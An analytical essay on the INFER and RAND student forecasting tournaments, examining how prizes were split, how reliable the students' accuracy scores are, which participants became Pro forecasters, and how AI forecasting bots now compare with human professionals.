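Each winning comment was worth $200, up to a limit of $1,600 per person. Bas_ reached the limit with eight comments and got nothing for the other five. The comment prizes came to $3,800, which is $800 more than the rules had promised. RAND didn't explain where the extra money came from.

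A student could therefore earn more by writing comments than by forecasting accurately. Bas_ won $673 more for five comments than the top forecaster won for accuracy, without finishing in the top five for accuracy. The accuracy fund was larger, but Metaculus divided it among more people. The top forecaster received about 13% of it, while Bas_ received 42% of the comment money.

This makes sense because officials had told INFER how much they valued the context around a forecast. A student who can explain which signs would make a North Korean nuclear test more likely gives an analyst something to watch for, even if the student's probability estimate is no more accurate than anyone else's.

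The judges' listed criteria did not include whether a comment proved right. For a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, Metaculus stated that a comment could win even if it pointed in the wrong direction, as long as the reasoning was strong. This is reasonable because if an event really has a 70% chance, the best argument for expecting it will look wrong three times in ten. But judges may reward writing that merely sounds convincing. The rules also banned automated forecasting but did not mention comments written by a chatbot, although the prize of $200 per comment gave entrants an obvious reason to use one.

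The prizes listed on the registration page included "one-year acceptance" as a Pro, a feature on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) blog, and an invitation to a RAND event. At RFI's 2025 rate of $200 a month, a full year as a Pro would have paid $2,400, more than any cash prize in the contest. Graduate students who couldn't win cash could also apply to become Pros directly, since RFI took applications throughout the season.

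By the time RAND announced the winners, the offer had become "potential" Pro status for selected participants. Metaculus had planned the announcement for mid-January, and the program closed by August 2026, so no winner could have completed the year.

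## How accurate were the students, and how many went on forecasting?

No published figure compares the students as a group with INFER's crowd or its Pros. INFER ranked the 2022 teams against each other and praised several individuals, but a team can win a contest among beginners and still forecast less accurately than the rest of the site. Anyone could enter the Policy Challenge, so the organisers could have compared undergraduates with everyone else, but RAND announced only the winners and their prizes.

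The only remaining evidence of the students' accuracy is the scores of a few named students. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much good forecasters usually beat the crowd by, and the Pros' results give some idea of that.

### How far ahead were the Pros?

The Pros finished 2022 with a relative Brier score of −1.04, the second best of any team, according to INFER. That score is a total for the whole season. INFER reported in late December that the Pros had forecast on 233 questions, so if all of those counted, their advantage averaged about 0.0045 per question. A forecaster would gain about that much on a yes-or-no question by giving the right answer 70.4% when the crowd gives it 70%.

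The average probably understates the Pros' skill. Nobody can gain much on a question where the crowd is already at 99%, and the Pros made about 60% of the site's forecasts, so they were partly competing against their own forecasts.

The 50 Pros in 2021 also beat the crowd. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) reports that some of their largest margins were on questions about China and technology. But they weren't the best forecasters on the site. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, came first in 2021 with a total score of −3.259, compared with −0.267 for the Pro team (lower is better). In 2022, only three of the ten most accurate individuals were Pros.

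INFER also wrote that the Pros became more accurate during 2022, citing a chart of their score over the season. If the chart showed a running total, like the one that the RAND Forecasting Initiative published for 2024, the line would keep falling as long as the Pros kept beating the crowd, even if their advantage was small and never changed.

### What the students' scores show

After the 2022 tournament, INFER invited five entrants to become Pros for what Tolchard called "outstanding accuracy". One was Samuel Sadrach of the winning Delhi team. On the eleven questions that closed around the end of the contest, Sadrach's relative scores on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site add up to −0.106, where a negative score means better accuracy than the crowd. The question on the Algorithmic Accountability Act contributed −0.113, so Sadrach did very slightly worse than the crowd on the other ten combined.

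Sadrach's total of −0.106 is an advantage of almost 0.01 per question, about twice the Pros' average. The eleven scores vary too much to conclude from this that Sadrach was twice as good. Their standard deviation is 0.047, so luck alone would typically move their average by about 0.014, which is more than Sadrach's whole advantage.

INFER also chose the five after seeing the results, and in any large group somebody will do well by chance. Suppose 100 entrants were all as good as the crowd, and their scores varied from question to question about as much as Sadrach's did. After eleven questions, the luckiest would have a total of around −0.4. That total would be closer to zero if entrants tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, as teammates probably were, but it could still easily be better than Sadrach's.

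Sadrach's total gives some indication of how the other entrants did. If INFER chose strictly by accuracy, few of them can have beaten the crowd by much more than 0.1 over the whole contest, or they would have taken the place instead. That fits a group of beginners better than one with exceptional talent, but the evidence is weak because some of the eleven questions may not have counted towards the tournament and INFER may have considered how active people were.

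One of the other invitations is harder to explain. The Aalto invitee, sanyer, did much worse than the crowd on the Algorithmic Accountability Act question, scoring +0.145, while the Delhi invitee, tango, scored −0.097, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Either sanyer made up the loss on other questions, or accuracy was not INFER's only criterion for invitations.

Students could also choose which questions to answer. Someone who forecasts only on subjects they know, or only when the crowd looks badly wrong, should score better than an equally skilled person who answers every question. Students could also quit a question early, and the site would score them only up to that day (INFER).

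A score near zero is also ambiguous, because forecasters could see the crowd's forecast and copy it. In 2024, the forecaster sanyer explained on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site that they had started from the crowd's 21% and gone up slightly, to 26%. This is a sensible way to forecast, but a student who follows the crowd will score about the same as the crowd whether or not they know anything about the subject.

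### How one question can top a leaderboard

The archive has a leaderboard for each season that lists RAND Forecasting Initiative forecasters by username, but it doesn't show which of them were students. A few students' usernames are public, but even for them, a rank can depend on very little.

The clearest example is the leaderboard for a single topic, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Immigration*, which closed in January 2022, before the student tournament. Sunny came first with a score of −0.659 after forecasting on one question. The second-place forecaster scored −0.576 on three questions. Nine of the top 20 had answered only one question, and none had answered more than four.

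Sunny's gain of 0.659 on a yes-or-no question means the crowd did at least as badly as someone who gave the right answer a 43% chance throughout. One question isn't enough to tell whether Sunny knew something the crowd didn't or made one bold guess.

The larger AI leaderboard, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, has the same problem, with 12 of its top 20 places each based on a single question. The forecaster cassandra, whom INFER named the most accurate on the site in 2022, answered 19 questions and ranks 16th, behind 11 people who answered one each.

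Season rankings cover more questions, but a few surprises can still decide them. The forecaster sanyero, who was new to forecasting when they joined the winning Future Bowl team, ranked 8th at one point in the 2024 season. The sixteen scores that the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists for sanyero that year total −0.68. Three of them total −0.72, so sanyero did slightly worse than the crowd overall on the other thirteen.

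Two of those three were versions of the same question, whether Israel would declare war on Hezbollah within six months or within twelve, so most of sanyero's rank came from two events. The third was whether a large social media platform would announce that it was labeling posts that AI might have written. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, sanyero gained 0.320 on that question and tango lost 0.148, a difference of almost half a point.

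### What would a fair comparison need?

INFER probably had the data for a better comparison, since anyone on the site could answer the tournament's 16 questions. It could have averaged the difference in accuracy between students and Pros on the questions both answered, counting only days when both had a forecast in place. Dates matter because someone forecasting in July has more information than someone who forecast in April.

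Sixteen questions would still have been too few to detect a small difference. If scores vary as much as Sadrach's did, it takes about 90 questions to distinguish an average advantage of 0.01 from luck, and more than 400 for an advantage of 0.0045 like the Pros'. A group's average varies less than one person's score, so comparing whole groups might take fewer questions. But adding students would help less than adding questions, because one surprising event can hurt every student's score at once.

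A later contest between AI systems, or "bots", and people is a good model. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with ten of its professional forecasters on the same 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so that the team wasn't judged on the same results that got it selected.

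### Who became a Pro?

INFER also needed students to keep forecasting, not just to be accurate. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes two imaginary forecasters: Alice, who starts badly but practises until she is good and contributes a lot, and Bob, who is brilliant but leaves as soon as he has a record to boast about. Alice is more valuable to the site, so a program that spends money recruiting students has reason to track how many of them stay.

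The organisers first advertised paid places for the top three individuals in the tournament, but they invited five. Three were from Delhi, one was from Aalto and one was from Edinburgh. INFER had planned for 100 Pros in 2022 and reported 86, so it seems to have had room for more.

Nearly 100 people took part, and about 5% of them received an invitation. The rate could be closer to 10% among people who forecast every month, since the prize paid out was the one for only 50 active forecasters. Pros made up about 10% of active forecasters on the whole site that year, so the tournament found some good candidates, but not at an unusually high rate.

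The table shows what is known about the five after the contest. Their ranks are from various points in the 2024 season, which ended with 167 people ranked, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

| Username | University | Later forecasting | 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Revmag | Delhi | Still active in November 2025 | 145th |
| sanyer | Aalto | Active until summer 2024 | 46th |
| efosong | Edinburgh | Active until at least about December 2023 | 49th |
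| tango | Delhi | Active until at least about December 2023 | 106th |
| samuel-da-shadrach | Delhi | Two more scored questions | — |

Four of the five were still forecasting well over a year after the tournament. INFER wrote in March 2023 that "a few" of that season's 85 Pros had come to forecasting through the tournament, so some tournament participants must have kept their paid places into a second season.

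Of the five, Revmag stayed the longest and forecast the most. By late 2025 they had made 1,456 forecasts on 242 questions, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That is more forecasts than all the students together made during the tournament. But Revmag was not especially accurate in 2024 or 2025. They ranked 145th in 2024, according to the Initiative, and 188th in 2025 with a score of +0.80, which is worse than the crowd. It is unclear whether they were still a Pro in those seasons.

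The Aalto forecaster, sanyer, had a better record but stopped sooner. They made 741 forecasts in all, then quit several open questions on 27 August 2024 and made no more forecasts for at least three months. During that time, the rank on their RAND Forecasting Initiative profile fell from 37th to 46th. The Edinburgh forecaster, efosong, had no 2025 rank on a later copy of their profile, and the last question listed there closed on 1 January 2025.

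Sadrach, whose research on French fines was the best-documented forecasting in the tournament, seems to have forecast very little afterwards. Only two of Sadrach's 13 scored questions closed after the tournament, and one of those covered a period that began the day after it ended. Pros had to forecast at least every two weeks, so Sadrach either turned down the invitation or didn't remain a Pro for long.

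### What happened to other recruits?

Mateo Rendon, who was not among the five entrants invited, also did well, earning a Pro Starter Award at the end of the 2022 season. INFER gave this award to unpaid forecasters with above-average accuracy and activity, and recipients had a good chance of being invited to become Pros. Rendon then became a Team Lead and led the team that won the Future Bowl. INFER says that seven of the ten Team Leads were also Pros, but not whether Rendon was one of them.

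The forecaster sanyero started on Rendon's team. The Aalto invitee sanyer has a similar username but a separate account, and their biographies differ: sanyero's RAND Forecasting Initiative profile lists a background in consulting, medical technology and software, while sanyer's biography lists mathematics and systems sciences. At one point in the 2025 season, sanyero ranked 25th, so at least one newcomer from the Future Bowl stayed for more than two years. But nothing in the biography suggests that sanyero was a student when they joined. Rendon's path is better evidence that a student tournament can produce a recruiter than that it can produce a supply of accurate student forecasters.

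Lennart Heim had the most prominent later career of anyone connected with these efforts. He went from Foretell ambassador to Pro Forecaster, and worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, studying the computing resources needed for advanced AI. In the interview with RAND, he said forecasting had helped him notice the growing importance of computing power, so it plausibly helped his research. But he joined RAND a month before it took over the program, so RAND didn't find him through a forecasting site of its own, and there is no evidence that he was a student when he became an ambassador.

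In 2024, RAND hired six other Pros as "adjuncts" to help its analysts use forecasts, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Jordan Despanie, another former Pro, who had started on the prediction market PredictIt, became a technology and security policy fellow at RAND. None of these people is known to have come through a student contest.

These are all success stories that the organisers chose to tell. Tolchard wrote that many tournament participants wanted to continue forecasting, but gave no number, and neither INFER nor RAND appears to have published any retention figures. The organisers' accounts are therefore little evidence of whether any of the other 95 or so entrants stayed after August 2022.

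The Policy Challenge adds no known Pros. RAND named no appointments when it announced the winners, and no later announcement of one is known.

### Competition from AI

AI systems may also have reduced the demand for trained forecasters. In the 2026 contest, Metaculus's bot team averaged −1.25 against the human professionals, where zero is a tie. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily have been luck. The bots had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026, but the gap was closing fast. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, projects that language models will match superforecasters around May 2027, with a range of April 2026 to May 2028. A government office that only wants a probability therefore has much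 less reason to spend months training students to produce one.
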